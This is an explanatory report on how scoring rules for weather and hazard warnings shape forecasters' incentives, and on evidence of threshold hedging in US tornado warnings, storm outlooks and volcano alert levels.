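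An agency may want more confidence before it warns several days ahead, so that it has to withdraw fewer warnings. But forecasts are usually less accurate at that range, and the index rewards a lower threshold for less accurate forecasts. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, argue that the index can also mislead agencies that use it to rank probability forecasts.

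The Gerrity score can favour warnings at even lower probabilities. When there are only two levels, it equals the probability of detection minus the share of non-events that forecasters wrongly warned of. If the event has a base rate (overall frequency) of r, each hit raises the first part in proportion to 1/r, and each false alarm raises the second in proportion to 1/(1 − r). A warning therefore pays on average when

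p/r > (1 − p)/(1 − r), that is, when p > r.

For an event that happens on 1% of days, forecasters would get the best expected score by warning whenever the chance is above 1%. This is because the score is "equitable", which means that all constant and random forecasts get the same expected score. Never warning would otherwise do well for a rare event, so the score has to reward hits on rare events heavily. The relevant base rate is that of the period under review, which nobody knows until the period ends. Forecasters might therefore begin by warning at 5% and later warn at 2%, as their estimate of the base rate changes.

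The Extremal Dependence Score, which one study used for the German Weather Service's short-range warnings, is even more extreme. Its inventors acknowledge that its best threshold is zero, so forecasters who want the best expected score should always predict the event. Such measures can help describe a finished set of warnings, but they distort the warnings when forecasters try to score well on them.

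### A score with a fixed threshold

Taggart and colleagues propose a family of scores called FIRM (Fixed Risk Multicategorical). An agency first chooses category thresholds, which are amounts of the hazard rather than probabilities, such as 34 knots of wind for a gale and 48 knots for a storm. It then weights each threshold according to how important it is for the forecast to be on the right side of it. Finally, it chooses a number α between 0 and 1, and the score penalises a miss α/(1 − α) times as heavily as a false alarm. If α is 0.7, the penalty for a miss is about 2.3 times as large.

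The total penalty is the sum of the penalties at each category threshold. If the wind exceeds 34 knots and the forecaster issued no warning, that is a miss, which adds α times the threshold's weight. If the forecaster issued a gale or storm warning and the wind stays at or below 34 knots, that is a false alarm, which adds (1 − α) times the weight. A forecast on the right side of a threshold adds nothing.

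To find the best level, start with one category threshold of weight w, and let q be the chance that the wind exceeds it. A forecast above the threshold has an expected penalty of (1 − α)(1 − q)w, and a forecast below it has an expected penalty of αqw. The higher forecast is better when

αq > (1 − α)(1 − q), that is, when q > 1 − α.

The weight cancels out, so the same rule applies at every threshold. The wind can't be more likely to exceed 48 knots than 34, so once q falls below 1 − α, it stays below at every higher threshold. The best choice is therefore the highest level that the wind has more than a 1 − α chance of reaching.

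The table shows the penalties for a wind warning service with α = 0.7 and weights of 2 for the gale threshold and 1 for the storm threshold.

| Level issued | Wind stays below gale force | Gale occurs | Storm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Gale warning | 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Storm warning | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |

A storm with no warning is a miss at both thresholds, so its penalty is 1.4 + 0.7 = 2.1. An online tutorial for the score lists 2.3, which doesn't follow from the formula.

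Suppose the forecaster believes there is a 45% chance of winds above 34 knots and a 20% chance of winds above 48. The expected penalty is 0.77 for no warning, 0.47 for a gale warning and 0.57 for a storm warning. The gale warning is best, which matches the directive, because 45% is above the 30% threshold and 20% is below it. If the storm threshold had a weight of 10, the penalties would be 2.03, 1.73 and 2.73, and the gale warning would still be best. The weights don't change the honest level, but forecasters can use them to see where better forecasts would improve their score most.

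The score also fits the cost-loss model. If an agency sets α to 1 − C/L and the weight to L, the penalty for a single warning is how much more a user loses than someone with a perfect forecast. Forecasters know every penalty before they issue a warning, which isn't true of the Gerrity score.

### The cost of crossing a threshold

The FIRM score discourages shading near a threshold much more strongly than the Brier score does. Suppose the directive requires a warning at 30%, and a forecaster believes the chance is 28%. If the weight is 1, issuing the warning anyway adds 0.30 − 0.28 = 0.02 to the expected FIRM penalty. Reporting 30% instead of 28% adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier penalty, one-fiftieth as much.

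This is because the Brier score gives equal weight to every probability threshold a user might have, from 0% to 100%. Raising a forecast from 28% to 30% misleads only users whose thresholds lie between the two, and it harms even them very little. The FIRM score puts all its weight on the threshold that determines the level. In the earlier model of shading, a benefit of 0.0025 was enough to tempt a forecaster who believed the probability was above 25%. Under a FIRM score with a weight of 1, it would tempt only those who believed it was above 29.75%, assuming that they care equally about a point on either score.

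However, the FIRM score assesses only the level. A forecaster who believes the chance is 35% could announce 90% with the same level and get the same penalty. An agency that publishes both a probability and a level can avoid this by adding the probability's Brier score to the FIRM score, since an honest report has the best expected score on both.

An agency may also want to be lenient about near misses, such as a gale warning followed by 33 knots. Taggart and colleagues offer a version of FIRM that reduces the penalty when the outcome falls within a set distance of the category threshold. With a distance of 5 knots, that warning would incur a fifth of the usual false alarm penalty. But this also changes which level is best, because the forecaster now has to consider how likely the wind is to exceed 34 knots and by how much. An agency that adds this leniency must therefore rewrite its directive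 too, or the directive will conflict with the score again.

### Applying the score to rain and heat

Taggart and colleagues applied FIRM to two years of daily rain forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales. They used category thresholds of 50 mm and 100 mm, with weights of 1 and 4, and penalised a miss three times as heavily as a false alarm, which implies a warning threshold of 25%. They compared an automated system with the official forecasts, which meteorologists edit. The two had almost the same average penalty but made very different errors.

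| Forecast | Over 50 mm fell with no warning | Warning given, but 50 mm or less fell | Share of penalty due to misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 296 | 205 | 87% |
| Official | 178 | 531 | 49% |

The official forecasts would have scored best if warnings had started at a stated chance of 34%, and the automated ones at 16%. This suggests the official probabilities were too high and the automated ones too low. The score can't show whether the meteorologists believed their figures or had raised them to be safe. When heavy rain is rare, the score also takes a long time to separate good forecasters from bad ones, since the two systems' average scores differed on only 32 of the 731 days.

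An investigator also can't work out forecasters' warning threshold just by comparing their misses with their false alarms. In simulations by Taggart and colleagues, calibrated forecasters who warn whenever the chance of a rare event exceeds 50% have more misses than false alarms, though we might expect equal numbers. One reason is that the event has a small chance of happening on many days. Forecasters issue no warnings on those days, so they can add misses but not false alarms.

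In *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts*, Loveday and Carroll (2024) used FIRM to assess Australian heatwave forecasts in 90 districts over four summers. The levels were no warning, severe and extreme. The Bureau of Meteorology had decided that misses and false alarms were equally bad, so α was 0.5. Deciding whether to warn at all had a weight of 2, and choosing between severe and extreme had a weight of 1. Nationally, only forecasts made up to two days ahead did better than never warning. Those made further ahead predicted too many heatwaves.

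The false alarms also made the service unstable. Of the heatwave forecasts made two days ahead, 42% had changed to no heatwave by the day itself. Loveday and Carroll used three summers of data to correct the bias, then tested the correction on the fourth. The corrected forecasts made six days ahead scored better than the uncorrected ones made two days ahead.

They don't blame these errors on forecasters who wanted to be cautious. A likelier cause is that the bureau calibrates its temperature forecasts against one set of gridded temperatures and measures heatwaves with another. But this mismatch gives forecasters two conflicting aims when they edit the temperature maps: to best match weather stations, which is how the bureau evaluates temperature forecasts, and to produce the best heatwave warnings. A consistent score for the warnings alone can't remove this conflict, because the same edit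 also affects the temperature score.

### Extending the score to risk matrices

Taggart and Wilke extend this approach to risk matrices in which the forecaster gives a likelihood for each nested degree of severity. Their example is an imagined river town with three water heights (3 m, 4 m and 6 m) and three probability thresholds (50%, 25% and 20%). The forecaster makes a yes-or-no judgement for each combination of height and threshold, nine in all, such as whether water above 6 m has at least a 20% chance. For that judgement, the penalty is 0.2 for a false alarm and 0.8 for a miss. The "risk matrix score" is a weighted sum of the nine penalties.

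Only three of the nine judgements affect the town's warning level, so the "warning score" gives the other six a weight of zero. In the example, residents say the decisions between no warning and Yellow, Yellow and Orange, and Orange and Red matter in the ratio 1:3:10. If the river peaks at 4.5 m, an Orange warning incurs no penalty. A Red warning is a false alarm at 6 m, with a penalty of 10 × 0.2 = 2. Issuing no warning counts as a miss at 3 m and at 4 m, with a total penalty of 0.5 + 3 × 0.75 = 2.75.

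In 2022, Taggart and colleagues advised against using different probability thresholds within a single public warning service. In their example, false alarms are nine times as bad as misses at the lower boundary, and misses are nine times as bad as false alarms at the upper one. The forecaster gives the middle level a 68% chance and the other two 16% each. Issuing the middle level has an expected penalty of 0.29, compared with 0.23 for either of the others, so the most likely level is the worst one to issue. Taggart and Wilke say their framework handles this problem coherently. The forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting honestly on each severity, and the matrix then sets the level.

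Taggart and Wilke tested both scores on a million simulated days of a heat warning service, with imaginary forecasters who differed in what they knew and how closely they followed the directive. Lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | Warning score | Risk matrix score |
|---|---|---|
| Good information, follows the directive | 0.0333 | 0.0658 |
| Good information, warns too readily | 0.0350 | 0.0689 |
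| Good information, warns too reluctantly | 0.0352 | 0.0693 |
| Good information, correct levels but wrong likelihoods | 0.0333 | 0.2175 |
| Poorer information, follows the directive | 0.0984 | 0.1882 |
| Knows only the climate, never warns | 0.2267 | 0.4178 |

Honest warnings score best, but only by a small margin. The forecaster who warned too readily used thresholds of 5%, 20% and 40% instead of 10%, 30% and 50%, which worsened the warning score by only about 5%, whereas poorer information nearly tripled it. An agency that ranks its staff by these scores will therefore mostly reward better information, and a skilled forecaster who warns too readily can easily rank above an honest colleague who knows less. The forecaster who gave wrong likelihoods incurred no penalty under the warning score, so an agency that also publishes likelihoods should use the full risk matrix score.

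### Scoring a range of probabilities

Some forecasts give a range, such as a 10–20% chance of rain. Mitchell and Ferro prove in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts* that applying the Brier score to the midpoint of the range, here 15%, is proper only if all the ranges have the same width.

The UK Met Office's risk ranges include 5–10% and 10–20%, which have midpoints of 7.5% and 15%. If a forecaster believes the chance is 11%, the midpoint score favours the 5–10% range because 11% is closer to 7.5%, even though 11% falls in the 10–20% range. Mitchell and Ferro derive a simple alternative in which the penalty for a range from a to b is (1 − a)(1 − b) if the event happens and ab if it doesn't. At a belief of 11%, the expected penalty is 0.0985 for the lower range and 0.0970 for the correct one. The two ranges tie at exactly 10%, as they should, because 10% is the boundary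 between them.

Mitchell and Ferro used real rain probabilities from the UK and Australian weather services to calculate which range a forecaster would report to get the best midpoint score. That range differed from the honest one in roughly 0–15% of cases, including 5% for 12-hour forecasts at Heathrow Airport and 11.5% at Perth Airport. These figures measure what the score would encourage, not what forecasters did. The measured skill of the forecasts hardly changed, so an agency that looked only at average scores could easily overlook the problem.

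FIRM can also score levels that stand for ranges of probability. Loveday and colleagues use it to compare a thunderstorm outlook with forecasts that give exact probabilities. The outlook has three levels (no thunderstorms, possible and likely), with boundaries at about 10% and 30%. Scoring both at those boundaries makes the comparison fair, because the exact probabilities get no credit for detail that the outlook can't express. Over Australia's tropical waters, the meteorologists did better for some user thresholds and an automated system did better for others.

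Those meteorologists had a rule for most of the tropics in summer. When the chance of rain exceeded 34%, they raised the chance of a thunderstorm to at least 30%, which put a thunderstorm icon on the public forecast. The Brier score would dilute the effect of this edit by averaging over all thresholds, whereas a score at the 30% threshold directly tests whether the extra icons were worth having.

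### Whose losses should set the threshold?

A consistent score makes forecasters follow a threshold more faithfully, so a bad threshold does more damage. In *A decision theoretic approach for issuing natural hazard warnings*, Economou, Stephenson and colleagues treat each warning as a decision that should minimise someone's expected loss. They give invented losses for an insured householder and for the forecaster who issues the warning. Both lose 100 in the worst case, when the heaviest category of rain arrives with no warning. When very little rain follows a Yellow warning, the householder loses 5 and the forecaster 20. After a Red warning, the householder loses 40 and the forecaster 70. These losses come from discomfort and putting up flood defences for the householder, and from embarrassment for the forecaster.

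Suppose a day has a 70% chance of very little rain and a 10% chance of each of the three heavier categories. Under these losses, the householder's expected loss is 14.5 with a Yellow warning and 19 with none, so the householder is better off with Yellow. The forecaster's expected loss is 22 with a Yellow warning and 18 with none, so the forecaster is better off issuing no warning, even though both agree on the probabilities.

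Economou and colleagues then worked out the best warnings for each person from rain forecasts for Devon. The householder's rule would miss 3% of the heaviest events. The forecaster's would miss 25% and never issue a Red warning. Under both rules, only about 1% of occasions with very little rain would follow an Amber or Red warning. The Met Office's own software rule, run on the same data, issued high-level warnings even less often than the imaginary forecaster, with one Red in the winter of 2013–14. The losses assigned to the householder and forecaster were invented, so this doesn't prove the Met Office's rule was wrong. But that rule had no stated losses, so nobody could tell whose interests it served.

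The threshold for a public warning should reflect the public's losses, and not the forecaster's embarrassment, except where false alarms make people less likely to respond. Because people have different losses, Economou and colleagues suggest a service in which people enter their own losses once and then receive tailored warnings. That could work for a business or a keen householder, but a siren or a radio bulletin needs a single threshold.

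Even an agency that consults the public may choose a doubtful ratio between the penalties for misses and false alarms. The Australian heatwave service treats the two as equally bad, although heatwaves cause more deaths in Australia than any other natural hazard. Loveday and Carroll ask whether health data would support a threshold other than the current 50%.

The best threshold may also depend on how far ahead the warning is issued. Taggart and colleagues suppose that withdrawing an early rain warning is 15 times as bad as giving no early warning and then warning at the normal time. When the threshold for warnings one day ahead was 25%, the best threshold for warnings two days ahead was 35% for the automated forecasts and 40% for the official ones.

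### Outside rewards and warnings that work

A consistent score guarantees that honesty is the best choice only for a forecaster who cares about nothing but the score. If issuing the higher level brings a benefit B apart from the score, a forecaster whose probability q is below the threshold t will still be tempted to issue it when w(t − q) is less than B. The agency can narrow this range of probabilities by increasing the weight w, but it can't reduce the range to zero. In principle, it could cancel the benefit by deducting B whenever the forecaster issued the higher level. But it would have to know B, and the benefit of avoiding blame varies between forecasters and from one storm to the next.

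Scoring can also discourage an honest warning when the warning changes the outcome, even if the forecaster has no outside rewards. Suppose an agency scores flood warnings by whether floodwater traps any drivers, with a threshold of 30%, and a warning halves that chance. A forecaster believes the chance is 32% without a warning, and so 16% with one. The expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.32 = 0.224 for staying silent and 0.3 × 0.84 = 0.252 for warning. The forecaster gets a better score by staying silent, although the directive calls for a warning and the warning would protect people.

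In this example, the score favours a warning only when the chance of the event without one is above about 35%. If warnings always prevented the event, that threshold would rise to 43%. The more effective the warnings are, the more the score discourages them, because it counts each prevented event as a false alarm.

Agencies can avoid this by scoring forecasts against the hazard instead of the harm. Loveday and Carroll compare heatwave forecasts with a heat index calculated from temperatures, which stay the same whether or not anyone hears the warning. This tests the forecasts fairly but doesn't measure whether the warnings saved lives. It also fails when people can control the hazard. If a dam operator holds back water after a flood warning, the river may stay below the threshold, and the agency will record a false alarm. To score the warning fairly, the agency would have to estimate how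 high the river would have risen without it.

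## Do forecasters hedge near thresholds in practice?

If forecasters shade their forecasts near a threshold, their records may show forecasts bunched at the threshold or poorly calibrated beside it. After more complaints about false alarms, forecasters might also require stronger evidence before they warn, or accept weaker evidence after more complaints about misses.

Bunching and poor calibration can appear only in forecasts that include a probability, but a change in how much evidence forecasters require can also appear in yes-or-no warnings. Three decades of US tornado warnings are available to study.

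### Tornado warnings from 1986 to 2016

Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, examine all the tornado warnings the service issued from 1986 to 2016. They call their approach archaeological because they use thousands of routine warnings to work out what the service valued at different times. They sort tornadoes by whether forecasters issued a warning before the tornado began, during it, or never.

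| Year | Warned before it began | Warned while under way | Never warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 26.2% | 7.7% | 66.1% |
| 2003 | 71.6% | 7.5% | 20.9% |
| 2011 | 70.1% | 8.5% | 21.4% |
| 2012 | 62.5% | 11.6% | 26.0% |
| 2013 | 52.8% | 11.9% | 35.3% |
| 2014 | 46.9% | 11.7% | 41.3% |
| 2015 | 52.5% | 12.6% | 34.9% |
| 2016 | 50.2% | 13.9% | 35.8% |

The share of tornadoes that forecasters warned of in advance rose gradually to about two-thirds, stayed there for a decade, and then fell to about half within two years. Among tornadoes warned of in advance, the average lead time fell from 18.8 minutes in 1986–2011 to 15.6 minutes in 2012–2016.

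False alarms became slightly less common too. In *Reevaluating Performance in the Statistical Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, Schoor, Gibbs and Camp report that the false alarm ratio averaged 73% in 2010–12 and 70% in 2015–17. In *NWS Tornado Warnings* (2019), a regional analysis of warnings up to 2017, Kennedy, Brooks and Correia also found that detection and false alarms both fell significantly from 2012.

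A loss of skill alone would normally increase both misses and false alarms. Brooks and Correia use signal detection theory, which treats skill and the threshold for warning separately, to explain why false alarms fell instead.

The theory places each storm on a single scale by how strongly the evidence suggests it will produce a tornado. Storms that produce one score higher on average than storms that don't, but the two groups overlap. The forecaster issues a warning whenever the evidence exceeds some cutoff. Skill is the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. Better radar increases this difference, so forecasters can catch more tornadoes without more false alarms. If they raise the cutoff instead, they issue fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes, and their skill stays the same.

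Brooks and Correia estimate that the gap was between 1 and 1.35 in 2008–11. They assume that a tornado occurs in one in ten of the difficult cases forecasters consider. We can use a gap of 1.2 and 1,000 difficult cases, 100 of them with tornadoes, to see what a higher cutoff would do.

| | Lower cutoff | Higher cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes with a warning | 70 | 50 |
| Tornadoes missed | 30 | 50 |
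| False alarms | 225 | 104 |
| False alarm ratio | 76% | 67% |
| Chance of a tornado when the evidence is exactly at the cutoff | 11% | 19% |

The higher cutoff produces 20 more misses and 121 fewer false alarms. Under the cost-loss rule, a forecaster who warns at 11% treats a miss as about eight times as bad as a false alarm, while one who waits for 19% treats it as a little over four times as bad. These probabilities come from the example, not from any weather service announcement, but they suggest how much priorities could have changed when detection dropped.

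### Was it the threshold or the forecasters' skill?

Brooks and Correia link the change to the aftermath of the spring 2011 tornadoes, particularly the one that struck Joplin, Missouri, in May. Official reviews were followed by calls for fewer false alarms. The disaster made forecasters less willing to warn, which is the opposite of what the forecaster's dilemma would lead us to expect.

The weather service did not put a similar emphasis on reducing false alarms for severe thunderstorm warnings, and the performance of those warnings barely changed in 2012. If worse radar data or poorer training had caused the drop in tornado detection, thunderstorm warnings would probably have suffered too.

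The tornadoes could have become harder to forecast. In *Analyzing Tornado Warning Performance during Individual Storm Life Cycles*, Chamberlain, Flournoy and colleagues (2023) matched 3,991 tornadoes from 75 outbreaks to the storms that produced them. When a storm produced several tornadoes, forecasters issued advance warnings for 68% of the first ones and 85% of those between the first and the last. When a storm produced only one, they did so for 56%. A year in which more storms produce only one tornado will therefore have a lower detection rate even if forecasters apply the same standard.

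The false alarm ratio fell after 2011, although those years were quieter and should have brought a higher one. Brooks and Correia point to earlier research in which outbreak days had both fewer misses and fewer false alarms. The mix of strong and weak tornadoes hardly changed, and the change explains less than a tenth of the drop in detection.

Another difficulty is that nobody counts the storms for which a forecaster considered a warning and correctly decided against it. Glahn (2005) raised this about Brooks's earlier version of the analysis. The method has to assume what share of the difficult cases are tornadoes, and Glahn asked whether that share might have changed as some difficult cases became easy. Brooks and Correia say the assumed value affects the size of their results but not the general pattern, which doesn't fully answer Glahn's concern that the share might change over time.

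The Critical Success Index avoids the problem, since it ignores correct decisions not to warn. We can calculate it from the probability of detection (POD) and the false alarm ratio (FAR):

1/index = 1/POD + 1/(1 − FAR) − 1.

Schoor and colleagues put detection at 75% in 2011 and 57% in 2013, using the weather service's official measure, which gives partial credit for a warning issued during a tornado. Combined with the false alarm ratios of 73% and 70%, these figures give an index of about 0.25 before the change and 0.24 after it. The periods don't match exactly, but this is close to the constant performance that Brooks and Correia describe.

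However, the index can stay constant while skill changes. In the example with 1,000 cases, the index rises from 0.22 to 0.25 when only the cutoff changes. So skill may have fallen slightly after 2011, alongside the change in the threshold.

### The effect of shorter warnings

The weather service also cut the default length of a tornado warning from 45 minutes to 30. The average warning became about four minutes shorter than expected from the earlier trend, a drop that would otherwise have taken more than 20 years.

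Shorter warnings can reduce detection even if forecasters require no more evidence than before. Suppose a tornado forms 35 minutes after a forecaster issues a warning. A 45-minute warning would count as a success with a lead time of 35 minutes. A 30-minute warning that the forecaster doesn't renew would count as a false alarm, and the tornado as missed. The average lead time also falls, because only successes with long lead times are lost.

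Chamberlain and colleagues attribute the lower false alarm ratio to the shorter warnings. But the example suggests that shorter warnings should raise the ratio, because a tornado has less time to form before the warning ends. Some other change must have lowered it, and a higher cutoff would. Brooks and Correia also consider the higher cutoff the more important of the two changes.

The results for tornadoes of different strengths fit a combination of shorter warnings and forecasters waiting for more evidence. Lead times fell for both weak and strong tornadoes, as we would expect if warnings became shorter. Detection fell mainly among the weakest tornadoes, EF0 and EF1, which probably give forecasters less evidence in advance. More tornadoes also got their first warning only after they had begun, as we would expect if forecasters were waiting.

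Forecasters may have both required more evidence and shortened their warnings, which could also explain why the false alarm ratio fell by only three points, compared with nine in the example. Requiring more evidence would have prevented some false alarms, while shortening warnings would have turned some successful ones into false alarms. The earlier three-year average also includes 2012, when the change had already begun, so comparing against it understates the difference.

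There is therefore fairly good evidence that forecasters changed their threshold, but this doesn't show that they were hedging. A tornado warning doesn't state a probability, so we can't compare what forecasters reported with what they believed. Forecasters who thought a storm had a 15% chance of producing a tornado might have issued a warning in 2010 but not in 2014, because they thought the public had become less tolerant of false alarms. The threshold apparently moved within about two years, and Brooks and Correia remark on how quickly the whole service responded. If a written directive had set the threshold, the agency would have had to decide openly whether to move it.

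The drop in lead time from 18.8 to 15.6 minutes may have done the public little harm. Brooks and Correia cite research suggesting that longer warnings reduce deaths until lead time reaches about 15 minutes, and make little difference beyond that. The extra tornadoes with no advance warning are a bigger concern, although most of them were weak.

### The record since 2016

The pattern seems to have lasted. The weather service's targets for its three main measures are a probability of detection of at least 72%, an average lead time of at least 13 minutes and a false alarm ratio of at most 71%. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) reports that since the 2011 financial year the service has met the false alarm target in 9 of the last 12 years but has consistently missed the targets for detection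 and lead time.

*The Tornado Warning Mess* (2024), a Mike Smith Enterprises blog post critical of the service, gives an average false alarm ratio of 69.4% for 2016–2020. Schoor and colleagues give 70% for 2015–17, so the ratio seems to have stayed just inside the target.

The index may explain why the service keeps meeting its false alarm target but missing its detection target. Meeting both targets exactly would require an index of 0.26, slightly above the 0.25 we calculated for the period around 2011. With an index of 0.25, forecasters could meet either target but would narrowly miss the other. The service had come under pressure to reduce false alarms, which may be why it met that target.

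But the targets may not have caused the pattern. The same pattern would appear if forecasters had ignored the targets and responded only to public complaints, or if they had come to believe that too many false alarms make warnings less effective. Bewley and colleagues also report that results vary considerably between local offices. Comparing offices that faced different levels of pressure over false alarms could help separate these explanations.

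No one has shown that the present threshold is better than the old one. Bewley and colleagues found that the service's parent agency, NOAA, has no official measure of whether its tornado warnings reduce deaths or economic losses. Brooks and Correia knew of no work that estimated the costs of misses and false alarms.

### Calibration of the storm outlook

The US severe thunderstorm outlook states probabilities as well as levels, so it allows a more direct test. In *Probabilistic Verification of Storm Prediction Center Convective Outlooks*, Herman, Nielsen and Schumacher compared reports of severe weather with same-day outlooks from 2009 to 2016 and with outlooks for the next two days from September 2012 onwards.

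They tried two methods of assigning probabilities between contours. The first follows the Storm Prediction Center's own practice and gives every place between two contours the lower contour's probability. In the second, the probability rises gradually from one contour to the next. A town halfway between the 5% and 10% contours would have a 5% chance of a tornado by the first method and roughly 7.5% by the second.

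By the first method, same-day tornado forecasts were too low at every contour from 5% upwards. When forecasters gave a 5% chance, tornadoes followed more than 10% of the time. Hail and wind forecasts were reasonably well calibrated, except that when forecasters gave a 60% chance of severe wind, it followed less than 60% of the time.

The tornado forecasts were too low both at and between the thresholds, so the errors weren't confined to forecasts near the boundaries between levels. If forecasters had been inflating probabilities to reach a higher level, tornadoes should have followed forecasts at that level's threshold too rarely. If they had been holding probabilities down to avoid a higher level, forecasts just below the threshold should have been too low, while those further away were accurate. Forecasters might have been reluctant to raise the level at every step, but they could also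 have underestimated the chance of tornadoes.

The 60% wind forecasts are more suggestive of hedging. Under the rules of the time, a 45% wind forecast was not enough for a High risk, even with hatching for especially strong gusts, so forecasters who wanted to issue a High risk for wind alone had to draw the 60% contour. If they sometimes drew it when they believed the chance was 50%, severe wind would follow those forecasts too rarely, which is what Herman and colleagues found.

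This is still weak evidence of hedging. Wind forecasts of 60% covered only about one in 100,000 of the grid points that Herman and colleagues examined. They calculated the uncertainty as if places far enough apart were independent, but one large windstorm can make dozens of forecasts right or wrong together. A few days when the forecasts were too high could have produced the result. With the second method, hail and wind forecasts were generally too high, but this bias disappeared at the highest probabilities.

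The tornado results also depend on how the map is read. When it is read as showing gradually rising probabilities, the lower tornado forecasts were slightly too high and the higher ones slightly too low. Because the choice between two reasonable readings can change an underestimate into an overestimate, it is hard to detect a forecaster who shades a forecast by two or three percentage points.

Herman and colleagues found that forecasts were better overall when probabilities rose gradually between contours. Their skill score, based on the Brier score, is zero for forecasts no better than the long-run frequency and one for perfect forecasts. It rose from 0.093 to 0.130 for wind and from 0.049 to 0.059 for tornadoes. Severe weather was evidently more common near the next contour, even though the official probability was the same throughout the area.

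Forecasters were already miscalibrated before the outlook's levels depended on its probabilities. In *Verification of Probabilistic Severe Storm Forecasts at the SPC*, Kay and Brooks checked the center's experimental probability forecasts from March to December 1999. Forecasts of 15% or more were somewhat too high, and lower ones were slightly too low. At the time, no table converted probabilities into levels, so forecasters couldn't have raised a probability to get a higher level. A high forecast that proves too high, such as the 60% wind forecast, may therefore reflect ordinary overconfidence.

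Bunching is even harder to test for in the storm outlook because every published probability is one of a few fixed contour values. In the archive, a 15% forecast looks the same whether the forecaster believed 15% or rounded up from 14%.

### Choosing the level first

A forecaster could also decide first that a day deserves a Moderate risk and then draw the contours that produce it. Herman and colleagues mention in passing that forecasters may adjust probabilities to match their idea of the level, but they offer no interviews or data on how often this happens.

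This habit would be understandable given the outlook's history. Kay and Brooks explain that the center based its first set of contours on the levels forecasters already used. For outlooks from 1990 to 1994, which included 1,106 Slight, 224 Moderate and 21 High areas, its staff calculated how much of each area had severe weather nearby. They used the 75th percentile of these figures as the typical probability for each level. For tornadoes, this gave 2% for Slight, 5% for Moderate and 15% for High.

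Kay and Brooks wanted forecasters to relate the new probabilities immediately to the familiar risk levels, so forecasters first learned the probabilities partly as translations of words they already knew. The center's conversion table later tied the levels to higher probabilities.

A forecaster who chooses the risk level before the probability isn't necessarily hedging. Someone with 20 years' experience may recognise a Moderate day more easily than a 30% chance of a tornado, and may work back from the level to an accurate probability. The forecaster is hedging if they believe the chance is 22% but draw the 30% contour to get the word "Moderate" on the map.

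The clearest example of forecasters changing a probability to obtain a category is the Australian rule for the tropics, under which meteorologists raised some thunderstorm forecasts to 30% to add an icon. If a forecaster believed the chance of a thunderstorm was 20%, the rule required hedging under Murphy and Epstein's definition. But the rule may also have corrected a tendency to underestimate thunderstorms, so 30% could have been more accurate than the forecaster's first estimate. Meteorologists applied the rule openly, so it is weak evidence about private incentives.

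Forecasters can also protect themselves through a warning's wording, without changing its level. Canadian severe thunderstorm warnings can include a reminder that such storms can produce tornadoes. Western University's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment* counts 1,660 warnings with this reminder in 2022, or 43% of all severe thunderstorm warnings, and notes that forecasters use it far more often than tornadoes occur. Including the reminder gives a forecaster some defence if a tornado forms, without risking a false tornado warning. It may equally be sensible safety advice, since a severe thunderstorm can produce a tornado with little notice.

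### A test that could isolate hedging

None of these studies isolates hedging at a threshold. The tornado warnings show that forecasters' standards can change when people complain about false alarms, but the warnings don't give probabilities. The storm outlook does, but in steps too coarse to reveal small changes. Neither record includes what forecasters privately believed before they decided whether to warn or where to draw the contour.

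Researchers could learn more from cases where an agency changed the level attached to a probability but not the probabilities forecasters could issue. In October 2014, a 10% chance of a tornado went from Slight to Enhanced in the storm outlook, and Herman and colleagues confirm that the available contours stayed the same. If forecasters cared about the level, they might have drawn the 10% contour more or less often afterwards in similar weather. Comparing the calibration of 10% forecasts before and after the change would help show whether forecasters' beliefs or only their reports had changed. Herman and colleagues combined the years before and after the revision when they measured calibration, so their results can't be used for this comparison.

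The hurricane outlook allows a cleaner version of the same test, because its probabilities move in steps of ten points and 60% changed from "high" to "medium" in 2015. If some forecasters had been rounding up to 60% in order to say "high", they would have had to say 70% after the change. Forecasts of 70% would then have become more common and been followed by cyclones less often, while forecasts far from the boundary, such as 20% or 90%, should have stayed much the same. A general improvement in forecasting would be unlikely to affect only the probabilities next to the old and new boundaries.

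## What happens when the level itself is costly?

A change in the hurricane outlook from "medium" to "high" doesn't oblige anyone to act. Other risk levels lead officials to evacuate towns or put extra police on duty, and some affect what a company pays to borrow. The people who assign these levels often don't bear the consequences, as four cases show.

| Level | Who makes the estimate | Who sets the level | Who bears the cost |
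|---|---|---|---|
| US volcano alert level | Observatory scientists | The same scientists | Residents, businesses and airlines |
| Torino scale level for an asteroid | Centres that calculate orbits | A published rule | Mainly astronomers, in telescope time |
| US terrorism threat level, 2002–2011 | The federal government | The federal government | Police, airports and travellers |
| Credit rating of a complex security | The rating agency | The rating agency | Investors, if the rating is too high |

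### Volcanoes

A volcano alert level sums up the state of a volcano in a word, number or colour. US levels describe what the volcano is doing. Japan's levels also specify the danger area and the extent of evacuation, so a Japanese official who raises the level in effect chooses the response.

In *Assigning a Volcano Alert Level*, Fearnley (2013) used interviews from 2007 to 2009 at five US Geological Survey observatories to study how scientists choose the level. She found, as Fearnley and Beaven (2018) summarise in *Volcano alert level systems*, that scientists consult locally and consider social and political factors because the uncertainty and the risks are both so high. Indonesian scientists did something similar at Sinabung in 2013. Ash columns rose 7 to 10 km, but people on the ground were in little danger, so the scientists held back the highest level until a lava dome was likely to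 collapse.

US scientists also have a legal reason to wait. A raised level counts as a formal warning under federal law, and people who use the alerts told the researchers that this discourages observatories from raising the level until they are more certain. Telephone calls don't count as formal warnings, so scientists can use them to share their doubts earlier with the officials on the call list. Everyone else has to wait for the level to change.

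Observatories often raise the level too late or not at all. Fearnley and Beaven cite an analysis by Winson and colleagues (2014) of 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes between 1990 and 2013. In 39% of cases the observatory never raised the level, and in another 39% it did so only after the eruption had begun. It raised the level appropriately beforehand in about 19% of all cases and about 30% of larger eruptions. Winson and colleagues suspect that some observatories are afraid of alarming the public or slowing tourism, and urge them to raise levels more freely.

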